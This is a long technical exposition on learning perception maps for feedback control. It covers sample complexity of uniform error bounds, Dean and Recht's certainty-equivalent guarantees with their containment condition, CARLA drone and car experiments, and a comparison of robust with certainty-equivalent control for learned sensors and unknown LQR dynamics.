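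Suppose, for example, that the sampled square is 2 metres wide, the training sensor is off by at most 5 centimetres, L_g and L_h are both 1, the kernel falls linearly to zero, and δ is 0.01. To guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres, a designer needs about 670 million samples with the square-root coverage and about 770,000 with the linear coverage. If each sampling round takes 0.4 seconds, sampling takes eight and a half years in the first case and three and a half days in the second. The theorem as printed, whose constant c is too small, gives about 2 million samples.

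### The best possible rate for Lipschitz functions

The improved rate matches a classical limit. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the fastest rate at which any method can learn an unknown function from noisy values. For a function with k derivatives and d input variables, the largest error over a region falls at best as

(log T/T)^(k/(2k+d))

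Lipschitz continuity corresponds to k = 1. The relevant d is p, because p coordinates determine what the drone can see, however many pixels an image has. With these values, the formula gives (log T/T)^(1/(p+2)).

No method that uses only the Lipschitz property can improve on this exponent in Stone's general problem, but a learned sensor may offer extra information. If a vehicle's positions are spread evenly along a 1-metre track, and the designer can put 1,000 images in order along it, then the 300th image must come from near the 30-centimetre mark, regardless of its label. The error of this estimate falls as T^(−1/2), which is faster than Stone's T^(−1/3) for one dimension. Dean and Recht suggest that future work could exploit a different kind of structure, which the vehicle's dynamics impose on the sequence of images.

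### Position alone and full pose

Both rates become slower as p increases. The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error, ignoring logarithms.

| Dimension p | Example | Published rate, 2^(p+4) | Improved rate, 2^(p+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train on a track | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | Drone at fixed height and orientation | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | Car on flat ground, with heading | 128 | 32 |
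| 6 | Full position and orientation in space | 1,024 | 256 |

The improved factor has two parts. Halving the error requires half the bandwidth, which divides the region into 2ᵖ times as many neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood also needs four times as many labels, because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of labels. The square-root coverage raises that factor of four to sixteen. Logarithms increase the total slightly. In the example above, reducing the error from 10 to 5 centimetres takes about 14 million samples, which is 19 times as many instead of 16.

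For position alone, these numbers are large but manageable in simulation. Improving accuracy tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data when p is 2, and 100 million times as much when p is 6. Dean and Recht argue that many problems in robotics have few dimensions. A designer can sometimes reduce p mechanically. For example, a gimbal that holds the camera's orientation fixed reduces p from 6 to 3 and the improved factor from 256 to 32.

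Halving the training sensor's label noise also cuts the required data to about a quarter, as long as noise is what limits accuracy. Even with exact labels, the designer needs training images near every position, so halving the error takes at least 2ᵖ times as many images.

Extra smoothness would help most in high dimensions. According to Stone's formula, when p is 6, halving the error for a function with two derivatives takes only 32 times as much data. Dean and Recht assume only Lipschitz continuity, so their bound does not improve for smoother functions.

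### Sampling near a planned path

Dean and colleagues collect data only near the path the vehicle will follow. Suppose a drone flies a route 300 metres long inside a square 100 metres wide. A corridor 1 metre wide around the route covers 300 square metres instead of 10,000, so sampling it at the same density takes about 33 times fewer samples. The reduction grows with dimension. If a corridor in six dimensions runs the full width of the region but takes up only a tenth of the width in each of the other five directions, it takes 100,000 times fewer samples.

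The corridor does not change the exponent, however, because the designer still has to sample it in all p dimensions. Sampling only the path would make the problem one-dimensional, but a map that averages nearby labels would then fail. On a straight path, every label lies on the path apart from noise, and so does every average of labels. If the vehicle drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the map still places it on the path. The sensor error grows one unit per unit of drift, so the slope bound S is at least 1. The robust guarantee requires S‖Φ_e‖ to be below 1, which no linear controller can then achieve for a double integrator that measures only position.

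The map therefore has to detect sideways movement in some other way. The random deviations in Dean and colleagues' training runs gave their neural network data on either side. Visual odometry instead computes the camera's displacement from the geometry of matched landmarks, which helps explain why it needed far fewer images than the network.

The saving in samples depends on the assumed slope bound S. Estimating S from data cancels much of that saving, because the estimate needs many extra samples around each training state. A designer who samples the whole region needs more data at the start but can then send the vehicle along a new path inside the region without collecting more. Neither sample count depends directly on the number of pixels.

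### Tighter bounds and other kinds of noise

Newer error bounds can reduce the amount of data needed without changing where the designer collects it. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to the data and penalizes the function's complexity. Complexity here is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel. The paper's bound adds the uncertainty due to missing data to the uncertainty due to noise.

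Many earlier bounds separate the noise from the weights the estimator gives it. This covers every input at once but makes the bound loose. Teutsch and colleagues keep the weighted noise together, bound it on a grid and extend the result between grid points, much as Dean and Recht do. In tests with one to three input dimensions, their bound was tighter than a widely used earlier one in every setting, by a margin that grew with dimension. Another earlier bound was slightly better when data were scarce, by up to 7.5%, but got worse as the amount of data grew.

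The new bounds also allow noise that Dean and Recht exclude. They cover several kinds of unbounded noise and, for noise with Gaussian-like tails, correlation between readings. A satellite receiver, for example, may occasionally make very large errors or stay wrong in the same direction for several minutes. If only the variance of the noise is known, the bound grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of its logarithm. For a million points, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 14.

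Their safe-control test uses a system with one state variable and partly unknown dynamics, not a learned sensor. The next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), and the controller learns f from up to 1,000 noisy measurements. At each of 1,000 test states, it looks for an input that keeps the next state above 0.05x for every f within the error bound. Under chi-squared noise, which has a longer tail than Gaussian noise, the share of states with such an input ended at 71.6%. The controller could not certify an input at the remaining states, but the system did not necessarily violate the limit there. Two of the three alternative bounds never produced a certified input, and the third stopped doing so after 50 measurements.

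To apply these bounds to a camera, a designer would place the grid over positions, since a grid over all possible images would be far too large. The bounds treat the sampled inputs as fixed in advance. Dean and Recht's sampling with resets satisfies this assumption because the noise in each recorded label does not affect where the vehicle takes its training images, though it does in a single continuous flight.

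The designer must also know an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which is as hard to obtain as L_h. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this requirement a severe limitation. It concludes that algorithms whose safety depends on such a bound cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice.

### Perception without a smoothness assumption

A perception module may be neither smooth nor invertible. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) treat the module as a black box that turns the true state into a perceived state. Each call to the module takes a lot of computation, so they try to make few calls.

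The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a whole distribution of values, to pairs of true and perceived states. The Gaussian process gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. The algorithm then trains two neural networks, one for the controller and one for a barrier function, which certifies that the vehicle stays in a safe set. The certificate has to hold for every state in the ellipsoid. If training fails, the ellipsoid may be too large, so the algorithm runs the perception module at the ellipsoid's centre and adds the result to the data. It repeats this up to six times. If training still fails, it returns the perceived states that caused the failure so that the designer can improve the module for those states.

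Adaptive sampling concentrates the samples near the edge of the safe set, where a small mistake matters, because a rough estimate is enough farther away. Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simple car model whose perceived heading could be wrong by up to 57 degrees, on a cart balancing a pole, and on camera-based lane keeping in CARLA. They started each run from a state that would become unsafe within a second if the controller did nothing. Without the Gaussian process, 58% of the car runs, 85% of the cart runs and 61% of the lane-keeping runs left the safe set. Both adaptive and uniform sampling produced controllers that tolerated the perception errors, but adaptive sampling gave fewer unsafe runs for the same number of samples.

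The method still assumes some regularity in the error, because it models the correction from perceived to true state as a draw from a Gaussian process with a chosen kernel. Training also checks the certificate only at sampled points, 320,000 in each round.

Sun and colleagues warn that the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole trajectory. If failures at different steps were independent, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs would have no failures. A uniform error bound avoids this problem because it covers the whole region at once.

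### Sampling where the task needs accuracy

Dean and Recht propose goal-oriented sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. It can help if the task tolerates larger errors in some places, but if the error must be equally small everywhere, every neighbourhood still has to be visited. Suppose that p is 2 and the vehicle needs an accuracy of 10 centimetres in a tenth of the region and 40 centimetres elsewhere. By the improved rate, the rest of the region needs 256 times fewer samples per square metre, so the total is about a tenth of what 10-centimetre accuracy everywhere would require.

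Recent work applies this idea to perception and related problems. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes robots that move to collect the most informative images while a perception model is still training. It recommends ergodic control, in which a robot divides its time among places in proportion to their expected value. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) instead selects data for training the controller, combining random starting states with a changing list of states from which safety is hardest to achieve.

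*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses data the designer already has. It repeatedly adds to the training set the examples on which the current design does worst, and gives a formal guarantee for the result. The guarantee concerns the probability of failure on new cases like those in the data, so it does not replace a bound that holds at every position.

Other methods learn a model or a controller for unknown dynamics. Werner and Peherstorfer (2025), in *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference*, stabilize a system while collecting data from it, and need up to ten times fewer samples than unguided collection. In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026), the controller stops exploring uncertain regions once it has learned enough to perform close to the optimum.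 A similar rule for a learned sensor would end sampling when further accuracy no longer improved control.

The amount of data needed also depends on the system being controlled. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn an LQG controller from existing data, and shows that fragile systems require many. It names task-directed experiments as a next step and recommends designing the system itself so that its controller is easier to learn.

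## What certainty-equivalent control loses

Once a designer has a uniform error bound ε for a region, a short calculation bounds how much performance the controller loses by trusting the perception map there. Showing that the vehicle never leaves the region is harder. Dean and Recht prove both, and then work out how many training samples are enough.

### The extra cost

Let c(ĥ) be the cost of the certainty-equivalent controller, and c(h) the cost of the same controller with perfect perception. The two loops share one linear controller, so they also share their system responses. For any given starting state and waypoints, the two runs therefore differ only by the effect of the sensor error, which is Φ_e e in the state and Φ_ue e in the input. The peak of a sum is at most the sum of the peaks, so

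c(ĥ) − c(h) ≤ ε ‖[ Q^½Φ_e ; R^½Φ_ue ]‖

The norm on the right is the weighted peak gain from sensor error to state and input.

In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = xʳᵉᶠ − 1.2x̂, the peak gains from sensor error are 1.2 to the state and 2.64 to the input. If the designer tolerates a deviation of 0.5 metres and an input of 2 units, the weighted gain is the larger of 1.2/0.5 and 2.64/2, which is 2.4. A sensor error of up to 5 centimetres then adds at most 0.12 to the cost. With perfect perception, the vehicle reaches each waypoint one step late. If waypoints lie between −1 and 1 and move by at most 0.4 metres per step, the cost is 0.8 with perfect perception and at most 0.92 with the learned map. The cost reaches 0.92 when the map is wrong by 5 centimetres in the same direction everywhere, so the bound is exact for this loop.

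Halving the sensor error halves the bound. Certainty equivalence can do better in other problems. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies a quadratic cost with dynamics that the designer has to estimate. There the extra cost grows only with the square of the estimation error, because a quadratic cost is nearly flat around its optimum, so a slightly wrong gain matrix adds little cost. Under a peak cost, a sensor error moves the vehicle directly, and the peak deviation can grow in proportion to the error.

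### Staying inside the sampled region

The calculation above assumes that the error never exceeds ε, but the uniform bound covers only positions with ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r. Let r_max be the largest value of ‖Cx‖∞ that the vehicle reaches with perfect perception, over all permitted targets and starting states. Sensor errors can push the vehicle farther out by at most ε‖CΦ_e‖, where ‖CΦ_e‖ is the peak gain from sensor error to position. The vehicle therefore stays in the region if r_max + ε‖CΦ_e‖ ≤ r, or

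ε ≤ (r − r_max)/‖CΦ_e‖

As printed, the argument uses the vehicle's presence in the region to show that the error is small, and the small error to show that the vehicle is in the region. This is not circular, though it looks so, because the position at any step depends only on earlier errors, as in the robust theorem. Unlike in that theorem, no geometric series appears, since the uniform bound already allows for an error of ε everywhere in the region.

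The guarantee depends mainly on this containment condition. The cost bound itself is just the superposition of two linear responses. The extra cost is at most a small multiple of ε when ε is just below the limit, but if ε is slightly above it, the vehicle might reach a place where nothing bounds the error, and therefore nothing bounds the cost.

The earlier example of a map with a fault at a single point shows the threshold. There r is 1, the waypoints reach 0.5 and the gain is 1.2, so the condition allows an error of up to 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The error of 0.5 at the faulty point exceeds this limit. If the map had returned 0.1 at that point instead of 0, the vehicle would have moved to 0.88 and then back to its target at 0.

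The designer can meet the condition by sampling a larger region, choosing a less demanding path, reducing the sensor error or designing a less sensitive controller. The last option has limits. In the unstable loop above, no linear controller has a gain below 1.2, however good the perception map is. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined such limits empirically in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* They gave visually estimated states to controllers that used either reinforcement learning or H∞ design with a model identified from data. The fundamental limits of robust control affected both the controllers' performance and the amount of data they needed.

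Recent proofs about other learned components use similar containment arguments. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* assumes that some ideal pair of observer and controller would keep the system inside a safe set, which is similar to requiring r_max to be smaller than r. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) study a neural network that imitates optimal controllers for several systems. They bound the error, here the difference between the network's command and the optimal one, only while the recent states lie within a certain radius. They prove that a system starting in a suitable ellipsoid stays there if this bound is small enough compared with the radius.

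Bin Mohaya and colleagues' error bound is very cautious because it adds the largest output the network could produce to the largest command it should imitate. For their main result, they therefore measure the extra cost in simulated runs. For each of 28 systems, they give a limit on the extra cost and show with 95% confidence that a new run has less than a 3.1% chance of exceeding it. The limit is below 10% of the optimal cost for 20 of the systems. This guarantee doesn't require an error bound that holds everywhere, but it covers only runs of a fixed length that start from the same distribution as the tests.

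### What the loss is measured against

Dean and Recht measure sub-optimality against the same linear controller with perfect perception. They call this benchmark optimal, but their proof works for any stabilizing linear controller, including a bad one. Consider the stable system x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w with disturbances of up to 0.05. A controller that ignores its sensor has zero sub-optimality because worse perception doesn't affect it, but disturbances can push the state to 0.5. The controller u = −0.9x̂ has a sub-optimality of up to 0.09 when the sensor error is 0.1, but it keeps the state within 0.14. A designer who wants good tracking therefore has to look at the total cost as well as the sub-optimality.

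The benchmark is also performance under perfect perception, not the best performance possible with the imperfect sensor. If the sensor error in this system could be as large as 1 everywhere, the controller u = −0.9x̂ could let the state reach 0.95, compared with 0.05 under perfect perception. Some of this loss of 0.9 is unavoidable because the sensor is poor. But ignoring the sensor would limit the state to 0.5, so at least half of the loss comes from the choice of controller. Dean and Recht's bound does not separate the avoidable loss from the unavoidable loss. If the controller is the best one for perfect perception, their bound also limits the avoidable loss, because worse information cannot lower the best achievable cost.

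*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares certainty equivalence with the best policy that receives only the actual observations. The systems can be nonlinear and random, and the cost is the expected total over a fixed number of steps. If the estimate always lies within ε of the state, and the costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state, the cost of certainty equivalence exceeds that of the best policy by at most 2Lε. The constant L depends on the number of steps, on how sensitive the costs and dynamics are to the state, and on how steeply the optimal future cost varies with it.

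This constant can be large. For the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w over 20 steps, with a cost of |x| at each step (capped at a high value, as the theorem requires), the bound is about 124ε in total, or 6.2ε per step, but a direct calculation shows that the sensor errors add at most 1.2ε per step.

Bozkurt and colleagues also consider a sensor that occasionally gives a bad reading. If it is usually within 10 centimetres but has a 1% chance of being wrong by up to 2 metres, the theorem uses the average of about 12 centimetres, while a waypoint cost would have to allow for the full 2 metres. The average is valid only if the chance of a bad reading stays at 1% whatever has happened before. This condition fails when a drone hovers over a spot where its map is wrong.

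Their paper also describes a case where certainty equivalence is unsuitable. Suppose the controller can learn the true state by accepting a small penalty. A certainty-equivalent policy never does so, because it treats its state estimate as exact. Similarly, a certainty-equivalent drone would not detour over distinctive scenery to estimate its position better.

### From training samples to a cost guarantee

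To turn the cost bound into a statement about data, Dean and Recht insert the uniform error bound with the best bandwidth. They sample targets from a cube of half-width r̄ = 2r_max, which makes the map reliable out to r = √2·r_max. The vehicle then has a margin of about 0.41r_max beyond its ideal path. With probability at least 1 − δ,

c(ĥ) − c(h) ≤ 4L_gL_h r_max (4p²σ_η⁴/T)^(1/(p+4)) ‖[ Q^½Φ_e ; R^½Φ_ue ]‖ √log(T²/δ)

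for large enough T, including

T ≥ 4p²σ_η⁴ ( 10L_gL_h‖CΦ_e‖ √log(T²/δ) )^(p+4)

The corollary also requires 2r_max to be at least 1 and at least as large as the blur b in the sampling positions.

At the start of their paper, Dean and Recht give an informal version with σ/T in place of 4p²σ_η⁴/T, where σ is proportional to the label noise. The difference matters when choosing a training sensor. Halving the label noise would halve the data needed for the same guarantee under the informal version, but would cut it to a sixteenth under the exact version, ignoring logarithmic factors.

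The second inequality is the containment condition, rewritten in terms of samples. Suppose that p = 2, σ_η = 0.1, L_gL_h = 1, ‖CΦ_e‖ = 2 and δ = 0.05. The condition becomes

T ≥ 102,400 (log(T²/0.05))³

T appears on both sides, so the designer has to solve for it numerically. The smallest suitable T is about 1.24 × 10¹⁰, where the logarithm is 49.5 and its cube is about 121,000. At 0.4 seconds per sampling round, collecting 12.4 billion samples would take 157 years.

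The containment condition accounts for almost all of this number. With r_max = 0.5, the linearly falling kernel from the earlier example and little blur, the proof's other conditions require fewer than a million samples. After 12.4 billion samples, the guaranteed sensor error is about 0.1, which is no better than the training sensor's worst error. A designer who only wanted this guarantee could use the training sensor for control instead of the camera. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.05 would take about 1.3 trillion samples.

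The result is very sensitive to the assumed constants. In the table, each row after the first changes one value.

| Case | Samples required for containment |
|---|---|
| As above | 12 billion |
| Gain ‖CΦ_e‖ of 1 instead of 2 | 100 million |
| Label noise of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 510 million |
| L_gL_h of 2 instead of 1 | 1.3 trillion |
| p of 3 instead of 2 | 9 trillion |

The drone cannot achieve a gain of 1, because every linear controller for a double integrator that measures only position has a gain above 1. The product L_gL_h is at least 1 because h inverts g. It equals 1 only if images change at the same rate everywhere and in every direction, which is unlikely with real scenery.

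The printed condition is too weak because the proof drops the kernel constant V_κ when it inserts the bandwidth and uses the understated noise size from the pointwise bound. Correcting both raises the requirement in the example to about a trillion samples. The condition is also far too strong in another respect, because the proof uses the square-root bound on coverage. With the linear bound that the same lemma supports, and the corrected noise size, fewer than 3 million samples are enough when r_max is 0.5. Collecting them would take about two weeks.

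Even so, the guarantee needs a lot of data for a simple two-dimensional task. Dean concludes in the dissertation that treating a perception module's output as an ordinary signal may be justifiable only when data are plentiful and errors are low.

### The drone and the car

Dean and Recht's simulations in CARLA used only 2,000 training images per vehicle. The drone's training data covered five laps of each of four circles, with radii of 35, 37.5, 40 and 42.5 metres. The car's circles were just over half that size.

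Three of the four perception methods, Nadaraya–Watson regression, kernel ridge regression and visual odometry, are fixed once training ends. The fourth, SLAM, keeps updating its map. It was accurate well beyond the training data and had large errors only where a tall building blocked the drone's view and where a wall and a statue blocked the car's.

The published results use only two of the methods to steer a vehicle. The researchers' code repository, *certainty equiv perception control*, lists commands for four closed-loop runs, which match the results in the paper. The targets moved around ovals, and the table gives the distance from the centre to the nearest and farthest points of each oval.

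| Vehicle | Perception | Target path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Nadaraya–Watson | 38 to 40 metres | Followed the path |
| Drone | Nadaraya–Watson | 32 to 40 metres | Became unstable |
| Car | Nadaraya–Watson | 20.9 to 22 metres | Became unstable |
| Car | SLAM | 20.9 to 22 metres | Followed the path |

All four runs used the same controller, a Kalman filter followed by a fixed gain. With its settings, the peak gain from sensor error to position is about 1.8. Even with perfect perception, the drone would trace an oval of the right size but trail the moving target by about 14 metres. The benchmark is therefore a rather slow controller. A sensor error of 1 metre would move the drone by at most 1.8 metres along each axis, which would add little to its tracking error.

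The containment argument explains the drone's two results. It works for a region of any shape, as long as the region includes every position that the errors could push the vehicle to. On the wider oval, the ideal path stays at least 2.5 metres from both edges of the ring of training data, so sensor errors of up to about 1 metre could not push the drone out. On the narrower oval, the ideal path comes 3 metres inside the smallest training circle, so the condition fails even if the map is perfect on the ring.

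The car failed because its training data covered only a narrow range of headings at each position. Heading is harder to limit than position because the simulation computes it from the velocity, and this controller's peak gain from sensor error to velocity is about 5. If errors stay within 1 metre, they move the car by at most 1.8 metres along each axis, but they can add 5 metres per second sideways. At the car's speed of about 14 metres per second, that would turn it by 20 degrees. The camera then records the street from an angle missing from the training data, the error grows, and the car turns further. SLAM avoided the problem because it matches landmarks, which remain recognizable from a new angle, and keeps adding images as the car turns.

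These experiments illustrate the theorem but do not test it. The training data did not come from the uniform sampling algorithm, so the uniform error bound does not apply. Even with the noise's standard deviation in place of σ_η, a gain of 2 and L_gL_h at its minimum of 1, the corollary would require about 200,000 samples, a hundred times as many as the experiments used. The theory also cannot explain the drone's success, because the bound on the map's bias is at least 13 metres, while containment on the wider oval allows an error of only about 1 metre.

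The published results show whether each vehicle stayed on its path but not how much the learned map increased the cost, so they cannot show how tight the cost bound is. Tests of perception-based control have since moved beyond simulation. Leeman and colleagues safely steered a real ground vehicle using its onboard images, but their controller allows for the map's error and is not certainty-equivalent.

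## Robust and certainty-equivalent control compared

A uniform error bound ε on the perception map supports a guarantee for either strategy. Dean and Recht use it mainly for certainty-equivalent control, but they also state the robust design problem for the same bound, so the two guarantees can be compared directly.

### One error bound for both designs

Suppose that the sensor error is at most ε wherever ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r. For a linear controller K, let c₀(K) be its cost with perfect perception, and let c_ε(K) be its worst cost over all sequences of errors within ε. Let G(K) be the weighted peak gain from sensor error to state and input. The errors add at most εG(K) to the cost, so

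c₀(K) ≤ c_ε(K) ≤ c₀(K) + εG(K)

A certainty-equivalent designer chooses the controller K_CE with the smallest c₀. A robust designer chooses the controller K_R with the smallest c_ε among those that satisfy the containment condition r_max + ε‖CΦ_e‖ ≤ r. Dean and Recht express this choice as a convex problem in the system responses. Because ε is a known number here, the designer doesn't have to search over it, unlike in the design based on the slope bound.

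If K_CE satisfies the containment condition, it is one of the controllers that the robust designer could have chosen, so c_ε(K_R) cannot exceed c_ε(K_CE). And c₀(K_CE) cannot exceed c₀(K_R), because K_CE has the smallest cost under perfect perception. Together these facts give

c₀(K_CE) ≤ c₀(K_R) ≤ c_ε(K_R) ≤ c_ε(K_CE) ≤ c₀(K_CE) + εG(K_CE)

The robust guarantee is therefore never worse than the certainty-equivalent one, and it is better by at most εG(K_CE). If G(K_CE) is 2.4 and the sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres, the difference is at most 0.12, on a scale where a cost of 1 means the vehicle has just reached a limit. By the same chain, if the sensor turns out to be perfect and the caution unnecessary, the robust controller's cost is at most εG(K_CE) higher than the certainty-equivalent controller's.

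Both limits are proportional to ε, so robustness matters most when the sensor is poor or its training data are sparse.

The chain no longer holds if K_CE fails the containment condition. The certainty-equivalent controller then has no guarantee, while a less sensitive controller may still have one. This can happen even with an accurate map if the training data cover only a narrow region, as in the 2020 experiments on robust control.

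### A sensor worth ignoring

Take the stable loop x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w again, now with disturbances of up to 1 and the largest value of |x| as the cost. With the controller u = −k(x + e) and k between 0 and 0.9, the worst peak is

(1 + εk)/(0.1 + k)

Values of k outside this range give larger peaks. The derivative of this expression with respect to k has the same sign as 0.1ε − 1. If ε is below 10, the peak falls as k grows, so the best choice is k = 0.9. This is also the certainty-equivalent choice, since it is best for ε = 0. If ε is above 10, the peak rises with k, so the best choice is k = 0, which ignores the sensor.

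| Error bound ε | Certainty-equivalent peak, 1 + 0.9ε | Robust peak | Robust gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Any from 0 to 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 0 |

At ε = 15 the guarantees differ by 4.5, well within the general limit of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. In this loop, the robust design matches certainty equivalence exactly until ε reaches 10, and then it stops using the sensor rather than becoming gradually more cautious.

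Giving the controller memory does not change the table. Let φⱼ be the effect of a disturbance on the state j steps later, with φ₁ = 1, and let s be the sum of the absolute values of these effects. The equations for system responses require the effect of a sensor error after j steps to be φⱼ₊₁ − 0.9φⱼ. The absolute values of the sensor-error effects add up to at least 1 − 0.1s, so the worst peak is at least s + ε(1 − 0.1s). Since s is at least 1, this bound is at least 1 + 0.9ε when ε is below 10. When ε is above 10, the bound is at least 10 for every s up to 10, and if s is larger, disturbances alone give a peak above 10.

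Beyond ε = 10, even a nonlinear controller cannot give a better guarantee. An error bound of 10 allows a perception map that returns zero for every position between −10 and 10. If every disturbance is +1 in one run and −1 in another, the controller receives the same readings in both runs and applies the same inputs, so the two states drift until they are almost 20 apart. At least one must then be almost 10 from the target. The sensor is useless here because its error bound is as large as the range over which the state would drift without control.

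How cautious the robust controller is depends on the stated error bound, not the actual errors. If a designer can prove only that ε ≤ 15 but the map's error never exceeds 3, the certainty-equivalent controller keeps the state within 3.7. The robust controller does not use the sensor and may let the state reach 10. A loose error bound can thus make a robust design perform much worse than a certainty-equivalent one, even though the robust design has the better guarantee.

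More data can remove the disagreement. This loop has p = 1, so under the improved rate for uniform sampling, the error bound falls as the inverse cube root of the number of samples. Ignoring logarithms, reducing the bound from 15 to 10 takes about 3.4 times as many samples, and both designers then choose k = 0.9.

The size of the sampled region matters too. Suppose ε is 12 but the bound holds only for |x| ≤ 11. The certainty-equivalent controller could let the state reach 11.8, where the error has no bound. A controller that ignores the sensor keeps the state within 10.

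Even with a poor sensor, a robust design can improve on certainty equivalence only if some controller is less sensitive to sensor errors than the certainty-equivalent one, and an unstable system may not allow this. In the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, for example, the gain k = 1.2 makes the state least sensitive to both disturbances and sensor errors. If the cost counts only the state, both designers choose k = 1.2 for every value of ε.

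### Unknown dynamics and a perfect sensor

Work on systems with unknown dynamics found a different trade-off. In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the controller measures the whole state exactly, and the cost J is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer estimates A and B from experiments, with an error of at most ε_M in each matrix.

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposed a robust method called Coarse-ID control. The designer excites the system with random inputs, fits A and B by least squares, and bounds the error of the fit by theory or by resampling. An optimizer then uses system level synthesis to find a controller that allows for this error.

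The model error acts like an extra disturbance that grows with the state and the input. Like a sensor error under the slope bound, it feeds back on itself, and a geometric series bounds the total. If the gain around this feedback path is at most γ < 1, the square root of the cost on the true system is at most 1/(1 − γ) times its value on the estimated system. The optimizer minimizes this upper bound.

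Let K* be the best gain for the true system, and let Ψ be the H∞ norm of the response from disturbances to the state under K*. Dean and colleagues prove that the square root of the cost exceeds its optimum by a fraction of at most

5ε_M(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ

provided that ε_M(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ is no more than 1/5. For the cost itself, the factor 5 becomes 10, plus a term of order ε_M².

Mania and colleagues study certainty-equivalent control of the same system, with the gain that is optimal for the estimated matrices. Let P be the matrix for which xᵀPx gives the part of the optimal future cost that depends on the present state. The extra cost is then at most

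200σ_w²dΓ⁹ τ²f(ε_M)²/(1 − γ²)

as long as this expression is below σ_w². Here σ_w² is the variance of the disturbances, d is the number of inputs, and Γ is one plus the largest norm among A, B, P and K*. The constants τ and γ now describe how fast the optimal loop settles: the effect of a disturbance after j steps is at most τγʲ times its original size. The function f bounds the error in P that results from the model error, and it is proportional to ε_M when ε_M is small.

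The robust bound is linear in the model error and the certainty-equivalent bound is quadratic, but the certainty-equivalent bound applies only to much smaller errors. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with equal weights and disturbances of variance 1, P is 1.95, K* is −0.79 and Ψ is 1.68. The robust theorem applies to model errors of up to 0.066. The certainty-equivalent theorem requires the error in P to be below about 0.0005, which corresponds to a model error of about 0.00015, some 450 times smaller than the robust limit.

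These conditions come more from the proofs than from the controllers' actual limits. A direct calculation for this system shows that the certainty-equivalent controller remains stable for model errors of up to about 0.47. Its cost is at most 0.9% above the optimum for a model error of 0.05, and at most 4% above it for an error of 0.1. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, as the theorem predicts, but over a far wider range of errors than the theorem covers.

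Certainty equivalence can still fail with a realistic amount of data. Dean and colleagues tested both approaches on a system with three weakly coupled states, each of which grows by 1% per step without control. They repeated the identification 100 times. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, and the designer had no warning when it failed. The robust method's optimization problem has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the designer knows to collect more data. When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilize the system, it often outperformed the robust controllers.

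A variant of the robust method that required only stability, without trying to limit the worst-case cost, performed almost ten times better than the full version. Mania and colleagues explain that once the model error is small, the stability requirement no longer restricts the optimizer, which then returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

### Why the two comparisons differ

The robust guarantee is never worse than the certainty-equivalent one for a learned sensor with a peak cost, but the certainty-equivalent guarantee eventually becomes better for unknown dynamics. This is because the robust method for the sensor minimizes the peak gain, which gives the exact worst-case cost over all error sequences within ε. In the LQR problem with unknown dynamics, finding the exact worst-case cost over all models within ε_M is computationally intractable, so Dean and colleagues minimize an upper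 bound on it. The certainty-equivalent controller can have a better guarantee because its proof does not use that upper bound.

Learning a sensor also differs from learning linear dynamics because the learned map's accuracy can vary across the state space. A perception map may be accurate on one street and useless on the next. The matrices A and B are the same everywhere, so an estimate of them from one part of the state space is equally accurate in every other part, and the LQR theorems need no containment condition.

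The model error usually falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so the robust bound on the loss falls as 1/√N and the certainty-equivalent bound as 1/N. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many experiments with robust control, but only twice as many with certainty-equivalent control.

A loss that is quadratic in the model error, rather than linear, also helps a controller that learns while it operates. Such a controller adds random noise to its inputs to learn about the system. Over t steps, noise of variance v adds about tv to the control cost and reduces the model error to about 1/√(tv). With a linear loss, the total extra cost is of order √(t/v) + tv, which is smallest when v is proportional to t^(−1/3) and then grows as t^(2/3). With a quadratic loss, the total is of order 1/v + tv, and the best choice of v makes it grow only as √t. Mania and colleagues note that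 this rate is nearly the best possible.

The quadratic bound extends to the LQG problem, in which the sensor is linear but noisy and the designer also has to estimate C and the gain of the Kalman filter. The permitted error depends on the system and can be tiny, so this result is consistent with Doyle's proof that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins. For robust control, *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) bounds the data needed for LQG control with unknown dynamics, including unstable systems. It uses coprime factors, which express an unstable system as a ratio of two stable ones.

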